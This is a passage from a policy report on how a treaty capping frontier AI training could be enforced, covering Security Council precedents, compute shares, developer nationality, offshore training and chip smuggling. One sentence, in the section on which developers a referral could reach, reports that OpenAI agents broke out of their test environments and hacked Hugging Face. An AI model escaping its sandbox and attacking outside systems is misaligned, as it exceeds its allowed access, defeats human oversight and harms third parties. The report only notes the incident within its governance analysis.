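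| Situation | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, Sudan (Resolution 1593) | 31 March 2005 | 11 | 0 | 4 | Referred |
| Libya (Resolution 1970) | 26 February 2011 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Referred |
| Syria (draft resolution) | 22 May 2014 | 13 | 2 | 0 | Vetoed by Russia and China |

None of the three states was a party to the Rome Statute, and the Council had evidence of mass killing in each. The result for Syria differed because it had an ally with a veto, and had little to do with how serious the crimes were. Events in Libya had also made Russia and China more wary. *The Security Council and the Complementary Regime of the International Criminal Court* (Hobbs, 2017) recounts that, within weeks of the Libya referral, the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised force to protect civilians. The bombing that followed helped to bring down the government.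 A state that hosts a data centre might likewise see a referral as the first step towards an attack.

Both successful resolutions contain a paragraph protecting nationals and officials of states, other than Sudan and Libya, that are not parties to the Rome Statute. Only their own state's courts can try them for acts in operations that the Council authorised in Sudan or Libya, unless that state waives the right. For Darfur, the paragraph also covers operations authorised by the African Union. The United States insisted on this protection and then abstained on Darfur. Brazil, a party to the statute, also abstained, partly because it objected to the paragraph. The sponsors of the Syria draft included a similar one.

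*The Security Council Referral Power Under Article 13(b) Rome Statute*, a chapter in a book on the court and powerful states, examines whether the referral power creates unequal enforcement by giving nationals of some non-parties immunity. For AI, unequal enforcement could defeat the purpose of a referral. Suppose the Council referred large training runs in C but left foreign companies solely to the courts of their home states. If B is the United States, an American company's subsidiary could finish the run in C under American law. The referral would cover only C's own companies, which may not be training anything.

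The Rome Statute allows for UN funding, particularly for referrals, but in both resolutions the Council also left the cost to the parties to the statute and any states that volunteered to contribute. An AI inspectorate could face the same arrangement, with its members paying for work that the whole Council ordered.

Cooperation was even weaker. Resolution 1593 obliged Sudan and the other parties to the conflict to cooperate, but only urged everyone else to. The court issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010. He later visited Chad, Kenya, South Africa and Jordan, all parties to the statute, and none arrested him. The judges reported several such failures to the Council, which took no action. In December 2014 the prosecutor told the Council that she was suspending active investigation in Darfur because of its inaction.

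The court has convicted one person over Darfur, the militia leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman. He surrendered in the Central African Republic in 2020 and was convicted in October 2025, twenty years after the referral. No suspect from the Libya referral reached the court until December 2025, when Germany handed over a man accused of crimes in a Tripoli prison.

In both cases the suspect had left the country that the Council had referred. A cooperative state may eventually catch a suspect who travels, but a data centre stays where it is. A referral would therefore work better for punishing a director years later than for stopping a training run in a country that refuses to help.

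### Reports of non-compliance

The Council can also act on a report from a technical body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual states. If its inspectors find a breach, its Board of Governors can declare the state non-compliant and must then report this to the Security Council. The equivalent for a training treaty would be an inspectorate that counts chips and reports undeclared training runs.

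The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, after it had refused to let inspectors into two suspected nuclear waste sites. The Council asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. The agency reported North Korea again in February 2003, and the Council did nothing. The Council imposed its first broad sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and 13 years after the first report. The sanctions grew severe over the next decade, with Chinese and Russian support, but North Korea kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The sanctions remain in force because ending them would take a new resolution.

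The Council moved faster with Iran. The agency's board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Iran kept enriching uranium, but the sanctions contributed to a 2015 deal in which it accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection.

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal, prevented permanent members from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. Any state in the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China reject the move as invalid.

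A training treaty could use the snapback mechanism: the Council would approve sanctions in advance, and a report from the inspectorate would bring them into force unless the Council voted to stop them. The main obstacle is getting the advance approval, because the United States and China would have to give up their power to veto sanctions in future cases, including cases against themselves.

The nuclear reports are also weak evidence that the Council can bring in non-parties, because North Korea and Iran had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. India and Pakistan never joined, so inspectors could not find them in breach of it. When both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Council unanimously condemned the tests and called on them to stop their weapons programmes. It imposed no sanctions, and both countries still have nuclear weapons.

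### A general duty on every state

A referral concerns one situation, but the Council has also imposed general duties on all states, which is a closer fit for a cap on training. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004 after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's nuclear smuggling network, imposes similar duties concerning weapons of mass destruction.

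Under Resolution 1540, no state may support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must pass and enforce laws against such attempts, secure relevant materials and control their export. A committee of Council members collects reports on what states have done and helps arrange assistance, but it cannot impose penalties. More than 180 states have reported at least once, though the quality of their laws varies widely.

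An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require every state to license training above a threshold, keep a register of large chip clusters and control chip exports. Security Council Report notes that in September 2025 Morocco suggested considering a 1540-style approach to AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors.

Morocco's version would miss most of the companies that train frontier models. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A company that trains a model openly, with its government's licence, could fall outside that definition. The resolution also did not restrict the nuclear powers' own arsenals. To limit OpenAI or DeepSeek, the Council would have to cap what governments may license, which is much closer to disarmament than to counter-terrorism.

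This kind of lawmaking met legal objections from the start. In the 2004 debate, India, Pakistan and other states questioned whether the Council could legislate for the world. The Charter empowers the Council to deal with threats to the peace, which critics read as specific, temporary crises. General rules with no time limit are usually made by treaty, which each state may accept or refuse. The Council's 15 members were making law for the other 176 members of the UN at the time, and five of the 15 could veto any rule.

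Defenders reply that Article 39 does not require a threat to come from a particular state, and that Article 41 lists its measures only as examples. States have also largely complied with both resolutions despite any earlier objections, and Pakistan itself voted for Resolution 1540. The Council probably does have this power, but governments probably tolerated its use because the duties were aimed at terrorists and smugglers, whom almost nobody defends. A cap on commercial AI would restrict an industry that many governments want.

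Egypt raised this objection again in June 2024, telling the Council in a debate on cyber threats that it "should not be utilized as a legislative body". Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. He would therefore pair the rules with help in gaining access to AI. A resolution drafted by the five permanent members would be especially likely to draw this complaint about fairness.

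### What the Council has done about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. In October 2024 it agreed a presidential statement on scientific developments and security. Such statements need consensus but create no new duties. According to Security Council Report, earlier drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports and mentioned expert advice, but the members removed both. The Council is a long way from capping anyone's compute, since its members could not agree even to ask for information.

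France convened a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first Council meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject falls within the Council's remit because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* said loss of control was "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent".

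The United States was flatly opposed. It had rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies in the previous September's debate, according to the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that this time the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said fast progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures.

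China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation and wanted technology companies to accept regulation by law. He also attacked major powers that use monopoly to keep their technological edge. China is thus more open than the United States to global rules, but Fu gave no sign in that speech that it would let the Council cap Chinese training runs. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for China's Xinhua news agency, that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus.

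Latvia convened another debate on 24 November, this time about technology and conflict. Secretary-General António Guterres told the ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India warned about terrorists misusing AI. The Council already deals with weapons and terrorism, and its members would agree on those more easily than on how large a model a company may train.

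The Council has also done little to work out how AI bears on a determination under Article 39, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. The paper adds that the permanent members lack the consensus needed even to create a new subsidiary body on AI.

### Which developers could a referral reach?

The veto puts nearly all of today's frontier developers beyond the Council's reach. The United States and China can each block a resolution about their own companies, because the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply under Chapter VII. France can likewise protect Mistral, and Britain can protect Google DeepMind's work in London.

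Permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies. The United States has vetoed dozens of draft resolutions on behalf of Israel, and it would have at least as much reason to protect a developer in Canada, Japan or South Korea if American companies had invested in it or supplied its chips. China and Russia have often shielded Syria and Myanmar. That leaves developers in states that no permanent member protects, such as Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011, neither of which had a company near the AI frontier.

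This option works only in a narrow set of cases. Suppose that in the invented run, C and D are small states without a powerful ally, but B, where the parent company is based, is the United States. The United States can then veto a resolution to close the sites in C and D. Each additional country involved in a run makes it more likely that a permanent member has a reason to object. Under the territorial and nationality rules, involving more countries instead increases the chance that the treaty covers the run, because any of them may be a party.

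The United States and China might choose not to use their vetoes if both had already accepted a cap, because they would then have a strong interest in stopping a company from moving its chips to a country outside the treaty. The Council could impose on that country what the two had already agreed, provided that Russia, France and Britain did not veto it and at least four elected members voted for it. This is the most realistic use of the Council, and it depends on position one having succeeded first.

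A disaster might also change minds, as the attacks of September 2001 did before Resolution 1373. A cap adopted at such a moment would be hard to undo, because any permanent member could veto its repeal. Drafters should give the monitoring body no expiry date, because otherwise one veto could block its renewal, as happened with the panel on North Korea. Incidents so far have not been enough. The Center on International Cooperation notes that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The American position had not softened two months later.

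If the Council is deadlocked, the General Assembly can condemn a state and recommend sanctions, but it cannot order them. It can also create a body to collect evidence, as it did for Syria in December 2016, two and a half years after the vetoed referral. A similar body for AI could compile satellite images, export records and testimony about prohibited training runs for any state that later gained jurisdiction.

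MIRI's treaty text, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the Security Council a modest role. Article XII lists an appeal to the Council, along with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, among the steps that should normally come before sabotage or military strikes. A party doesn't need the Council's approval, however, and may skip the appeal in an emergency. If the violator is a small state without a patron, the appeal might lead to binding sanctions, or even authorisation that would make force lawful. The United States or China would veto a resolution against itself, and the next steps on the list would then be against a nuclear power.

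## Which developers each trigger would reach

The four positions differ first on which developers a treaty would reach, and much of that disagreement can be tested with data. The location and nationality triggers need separate figures.

A country can be home to companies in many parts of the AI supply chain but host production in few of them, or the reverse. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but production on Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, the numbers are one and four. They add that neither link alone establishes government control. Likewise, a treaty can legally cover a training run even if the responsible government has little power over it.

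### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

The estimate, published in October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that customs records work so well here because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, where a factory joins the processor and its memory. Analysts can therefore follow shipments from one starting point. The result also depends on counting computing power rather than chips, because China has about 18% of the chips but many of them are weaker models.

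The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses the same data, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Customs data show which country a shipment of chips entered, but not whether someone later smuggled the chips elsewhere or who uses them over the internet. A running total since 2022 also counts old chips that may no longer be in service.

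As a rough check, a separate Epoch AI list of large clusters put about three quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China in May 2025, with only marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. The two methods agree closely on the United States but not on China, and they put the rest of the world's share between 10% and 18%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location does not necessarily show who uses it, which applies to both methods.

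### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. These estimates are based on company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports.

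The two American figures, 72% by location and 71% by ownership, are close only by coincidence. The five companies have many chips in other countries, while other owners, such as SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave, have many in the United States. One Chinese figure is almost twice the other, and smuggled chips could explain much of the difference.

Ownership of computing capacity is also the wrong measure for a nationality trigger, which applies to the developer, not the cloud company that supplies it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A regulator who looked only at owners would find Microsoft and Amazon but miss OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers in the world.

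### Why neither figure measures frontier training

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

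Four months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave central estimates for each of the five, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's AI business, the former xAI. The total is about 6.1 million.

The world total is uncertain because data centres take months to install chips. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If the delay was three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it was six months, 12 million were running and they used 51%.

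Training uses only part of this compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute, and less than 4% of the world's total, since OpenAI had 10% to 15% of that total.

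A country with a very small share of compute could therefore easily host a frontier run. One percent of 16 million H100-equivalents is 160,000, nearly three times the roughly 58,000 that the hypothetical run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need for 100 days. The 18% of compute outside the United States and China could support about 50 such runs at once. A group of states' compute share shows only how many runs it could host, and the actual number may be very different.

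Data on the models themselves come closer to what a treaty needs. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of the models in an Epoch AI database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the evidence for the newest models is thin. Counting models instead of compute makes the field look much less concentrated. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, but many of those models are far below the frontier.

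### The main developers

The table lists eleven developers at or near the frontier. It gives countries rather than U.S. states such as Delaware or Texas, because only countries would join the treaty.

| Developer | Place of incorporation | Ultimate parent | Known training sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | OpenAI Foundation (US) | Abilene, Texas; other rented sites, not all disclosed |
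| Anthropic | United States | None | Amazon's campus in Indiana; probably Mississippi; rents capacity in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (the original London company) | Alphabet (US) | More than one Google data centre; locations undisclosed |
| Meta | United States | Meta Platforms (US) | Ohio cluster built for training; full list unknown |
| SpaceX's AI business | United States | SpaceX (US) | Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis |
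| DeepSeek | China | None known; its founder controls it | Unknown |
| Moonshot | China (operating company); holding company unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; Alibaba has held a large minority stake | Unknown |
| Alibaba | China (operating companies) | Alibaba Group: Cayman Islands company run from China | Unknown |
| ByteDance | China (operating companies) | ByteDance Ltd: Cayman Islands company run from China | Unknown |
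| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | None known | Unknown |
| Mistral | France | None | Unknown for its latest models |

Some of these company details will soon be out of date. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) carries a headline about Elon Musk renaming SpaceX's AI business "SpaceX Super Intelligence" in October. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was about to go public. Neither change affects a developer's nationality under any of the usual tests.

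Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, but Epoch AI does not know how much compute they use for this. Both companies are American, so adding them to the list would not change which states matter.

The evidence for the last column is the weakest. Anthropic is one of the better documented cases. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the Indiana campus at the end of 2025, or about 40% of its estimated total. A data centre in Mississippi with about 200,000 more is probably also for Anthropic. The rest is spread over rented sites that outsiders cannot easily match to a customer. In 2026 Anthropic also rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI. The host state stayed the same when the developer changed, which makes the job simpler for a regulator that tracks chips.

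There is little public information about where Chinese developers train their models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the documents published with the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform. Among notable labs, only Zhipu recorded training on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too, but its documents do not mention it. Developers that don't disclose their chips are unlikely to disclose which data centers they used. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly in third countries such as Thailand, but China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. They are not enough evidence to include Thailand in the table.

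### A simple rule for coverage

Let P be the set of states party to the treaty, H the set of states where the chips for a training run are located, and N the developer's state.

- A compute-location trigger covers the run if at least one state in H is also in P.
- A developer-nationality trigger covers the run if N is in P.

For the invented run, H contains C and D, while N is A or B depending on the test.

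Any share of the computing satisfies the location half of the rule, so the results below show the most that each membership could reach. In these results, N is the state where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, as in the American chip rules, because this test gives a plausible answer for every developer in the table.

| Parties | Compute on their territory | Developers reached by location | Developers reached by nationality |
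|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 82% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX; almost certainly Google DeepMind and the five Chinese developers; perhaps Mistral | All except Mistral |
| The United States and its allies, without China | Between 72% and 90% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX; almost certainly Google DeepMind; probably Mistral | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX and Mistral |
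| Every state except the United States and China | 18% | Perhaps Mistral; others only for runs they place abroad | Mistral |
| Members of the Rome Statute | Less than 18% | Perhaps Mistral; others only for runs they place in a member | Mistral |

"Allies" here means the other members of NATO, plus Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Their share of the remaining 18% determines where the second row falls between its two limits. The cluster data suggest that the large European economies and Japan add little, so the true figure is probably nearer the lower limit of 72%.

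#### The United States and China

A nationality trigger would cover ten of the eleven developers, and a location trigger would probably also cover most or all of those developers' current runs. These two governments' choice of trigger therefore makes little difference for today's frontier runs. It matters for the 18% of compute on other states' territory. If an American company trained a model in Norway, only a nationality trigger would cover the run.

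This is strong evidence for position one. No other pair of states reaches nearly as many developers, and including a third state would add at most one developer from the table. Mistral is a significant omission, but France alone could cover it.

#### The United States and its allies

A treaty without China would miss only about 10% of the world's compute but five of the eleven developers. That 10% is about 1.6 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 25 runs of the hypothetical size at once if the chips perform as rated. The treaty would slow or stop most of the leading developers while their closest competitors carried on.

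A location rule would still cover a Chinese company that trained on rented chips in a member state. ByteDance is the most likely case. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel calls it a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He does not say where those chips are or whether ByteDance trains its largest models on them, so ByteDance does not belong in the second row.

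#### Every state except the two

A treaty with this membership would cover about 190 states but only one frontier developer for certain. That weakens position two, because no developer in the table has disclosed a frontier training run that those governments could stop today.

The 18% still matters because it could host new runs, and Microsoft is building large sites in Norway and Britain. If American developers begin to train there, they will be added to the third row. For now, a treaty of this kind would mostly regulate future runs.

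#### The members of the Rome Statute

About 120 states belong to the International Criminal Court, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Norway. The United States and China are not members. India, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which host or plan a good deal of the capacity outside those two countries, are not members either. The members' share of compute must therefore be well below 18%.

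Pearce recommends the court as a model for its procedures, not its membership, so this result does not count against his recommendation. But it suggests that an AI treaty started by the same governments would not cover much of the frontier. The court can reach crimes in dozens of countries because people commit crimes everywhere, whereas frontier training happens in very few places.

Measuring by chip ownership barely changes the order of the four memberships. American and Chinese companies own at least 76% of the world's compute, and American companies alone own at least 71%. Companies from all other countries own less than 24%, because the remainder also includes the American companies CoreWeave and SpaceX.

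### Google DeepMind and the test of nationality

All these results use one test of corporate nationality, and a different test could change them. Google DeepMind, for example, was founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. It would count as British under a test based on registration or headquarters, but as American under one based on ownership or ultimate control.

The central estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what the five large American developers use together. The estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Even 1 million would be enough for 17 runs of the hypothetical size.

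The next table shows how many of the eleven developers a nationality trigger would reach under each of four tests. Moonshot is classed as Chinese throughout, and Britain is assumed to extend the treaty to the Cayman Islands when it joins.

| Test | US and China | US and allies | Every state except the two | Rome Statute members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
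| Registration of the company that trains the model | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Registration of the ultimate parent | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Any of these, or the developer's own headquarters | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

If jurisdiction depends only on where the company that trains the model is registered, the United States and China cannot reach Google DeepMind, which is registered in Britain. If it depends only on where the ultimate parent is registered, they can reach Google DeepMind but not Alibaba or ByteDance, whose parents are registered in the Cayman Islands. If either registration is enough, they can reach all three, and the number of developers that the Rome Statute members can reach rises from one to four.

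Those four differ in practical value. The Cayman Islands could fine a holding company or strike it off the register, but it has no authority over the engineers, managers and data centres in China, so it would have little practical power over Alibaba and ByteDance. Britain would have real power over Google DeepMind, because many of the senior researchers and managers live in London and British courts could punish them.

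Britain could not be sure of stopping a Google DeepMind training run. Google owns the chips, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind, a London company, with a research group based largely in California. Google DeepMind is now a division whose staff work for more than one legal entity. A treaty would have to say whether the developer is the company that employs the researchers, supplies the chips or releases the model. Under either of the last two definitions, the developer would usually be Google, and Britain would lose its claim to jurisdiction.

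Statisticians face the same problem and use different methods to assign multinational models to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns a model to the country of the main organisation behind it, while Poleg's chart divides multinational models among the countries involved. A Gemini model built in London and California could therefore count as American, British or partly both. The difference is harmless in a chart, but a treaty that used national shares to decide who must ratify would need to specify one method.

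Under the combined test recommended in the discussion of position three, Google DeepMind's classification does not matter for the first two memberships, because its parent is in the United States. Whether it counts as British would matter only for a treaty without the United States, and the UK's claim over it would then be the most valuable one the treaty had.

### Data that would change the results

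The most useful missing information is where each large training run takes place. More than half of the world's AI compute is at sites that Epoch AI has not yet mapped, and even at a mapped site the tenant may be unknown. One confirmed frontier run in Malaysia or Norway would add its developer to the third row of the membership table, and a run in Norway would also add it to the fourth.

Information on Chinese developers would matter almost as much. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the five large American developers so far. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how the Chinese total divides among DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others, or how much of their training happens in China. If much of that training happened abroad, the second membership would lose less by leaving China out.

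National compute shares could become a much better indicator of frontier training, even without any new disclosure, if the leading companies grow fast enough. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A treaty that covered those two companies would then cover most of the chips.

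The threshold may matter more than any of this. The eleven developers are the relevant ones for a treaty with a threshold of about 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, many universities and ordinary companies could afford a run that reached it. The table would then need to include the South Korean developers and many others in Europe, India and the Gulf. The United States and China would still cover the largest runs but no longer nearly all the developers, and each additional party would bring in more of them.

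## Whether developers or their home states can leave the treaty's reach

The figures for which developers each trigger would reach are for late 2026 and could soon be out of date. A developer can train in another country, use chips that no regulator has recorded, or move its headquarters and staff. Its home state can also withdraw from the treaty.

### Training abroad

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of a location rule. When they began in 2022, they stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips but not from renting them in other countries. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

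Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, collects the best-documented cases of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan considered these rentals legal under American law as of May 2026, though American officials now dispute that for some of them.

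Tencent's 15,000 chips equal about 34,000 H100s under the performance ratings in the American rules, so they would need about 170 days for the hypothetical run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If INF Tech's chips are B200s, they would need about three years for the same run, but little more than two days to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Tan plays down the INF Tech case because the company had far too few chips to train a new frontier model, but that reasoning holds only for a treaty with a high threshold, not for MIRI's.

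Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, summarises a Financial Times report that dates the companies' move abroad to April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. By the end of that year, Alibaba and ByteDance were already running parts of their largest training runs in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. DeepSeek could keep training at home because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans.

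Moonshot depends on foreign chips even more. A person with knowledge of its operations, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, said the company rents its training chips and prefers overseas providers. If it lost them all, the gap between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more, and capacity inside China could not make up for the loss.

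These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and no Chinese developer has disclosed a training site. A company that trains abroad to avoid one government's rules comes under another's, so if the accounts are right, governments outside the United States and China have had jurisdiction over training by Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, three of the eleven main developers. This favors position two more than the 18% of compute on those governments' territory would suggest.

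A territorial rule binds a company only while the company stays in that territory. When Chinese companies expected tighter American rules in November 2026, some tried to reserve foreign capacity in advance, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. After the remote-access rule was introduced, Moonshot stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies. Chinese companies had gone abroad because chips were scarce at home. Under a treaty they would go because of a cap at home, but in both cases a rule tied to one territory gives them a reason to use another.

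The cost of computing and the need to build data centres would do little to slow a developer trying to leave the treaty's reach. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Asian operators were left with spare capacity after the rule and tried to sell it to American customers, so the buildings and power supply already exist. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour, 7% less than at the end of October. At that price, and at the chips' rated speed, the hypothetical training run would cost a little under $300 million, which a leading developer can afford.

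A shortage of willing hosts with enough chips can slow this exit. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports Singapore's position that it does not enforce unilateral American export controls, though it prosecutes fraud and breaches of its own laws. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Neither policy limits what data center tenants may train. If both countries ratified a treaty with a location trigger, they would be enforcing their own law, and Singapore's objection to enforcing foreign rules would no longer apply.

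### Chips outside official channels

A treaty also depends on knowing where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

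Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 280,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each is likely to handle. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, which are close for estimates of an illegal trade. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling.

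Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. One plausible explanation is that exporters without permits have a reason to hide these shipments, while buyers in China don't, because selling the chips is legal there. However, two countries' trade figures seldom match, and not every server contains AI chips. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the largest American indictment, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

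The true total may be higher. In November 2026 The Information alleged that a network of companies had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, and linked the network to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Reuters could not verify this, and Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally. In April, Epoch AI had attributed only about 50,000 chips to Megaspeed.

Smuggling threatens a low cap much more than a high one. In principle, 660,000 H100-equivalents could support about 11 runs of the hypothetical size at once, but many buyers have far too few chips for even one. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A buyer with that many could not attempt a frontier run but could reach MIRI's cap within about two months.

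A location trigger would still apply to smuggled chips if China were a party, since the chips are on its territory, but it would be hard to prove they are there. Barnett points out that smuggled chips leave no formal trail in the financial and supply-chain records that governments would use to find them, and that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips. In November 2026, The Business Times reported that traders in China were stockpiling restricted chips for fear of a crackdown. The Chinese government could order owners to declare their chips without accusing them of any offence under Chinese law, but the US government would have to trust the list.

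Diversion also makes the nationality trigger harder to apply. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, says Megaspeed has a complex set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. If investigators cannot tell who ultimately owns the largest importer in the region, a rule based on the ultimate parent will sometimes fail for lack of evidence.

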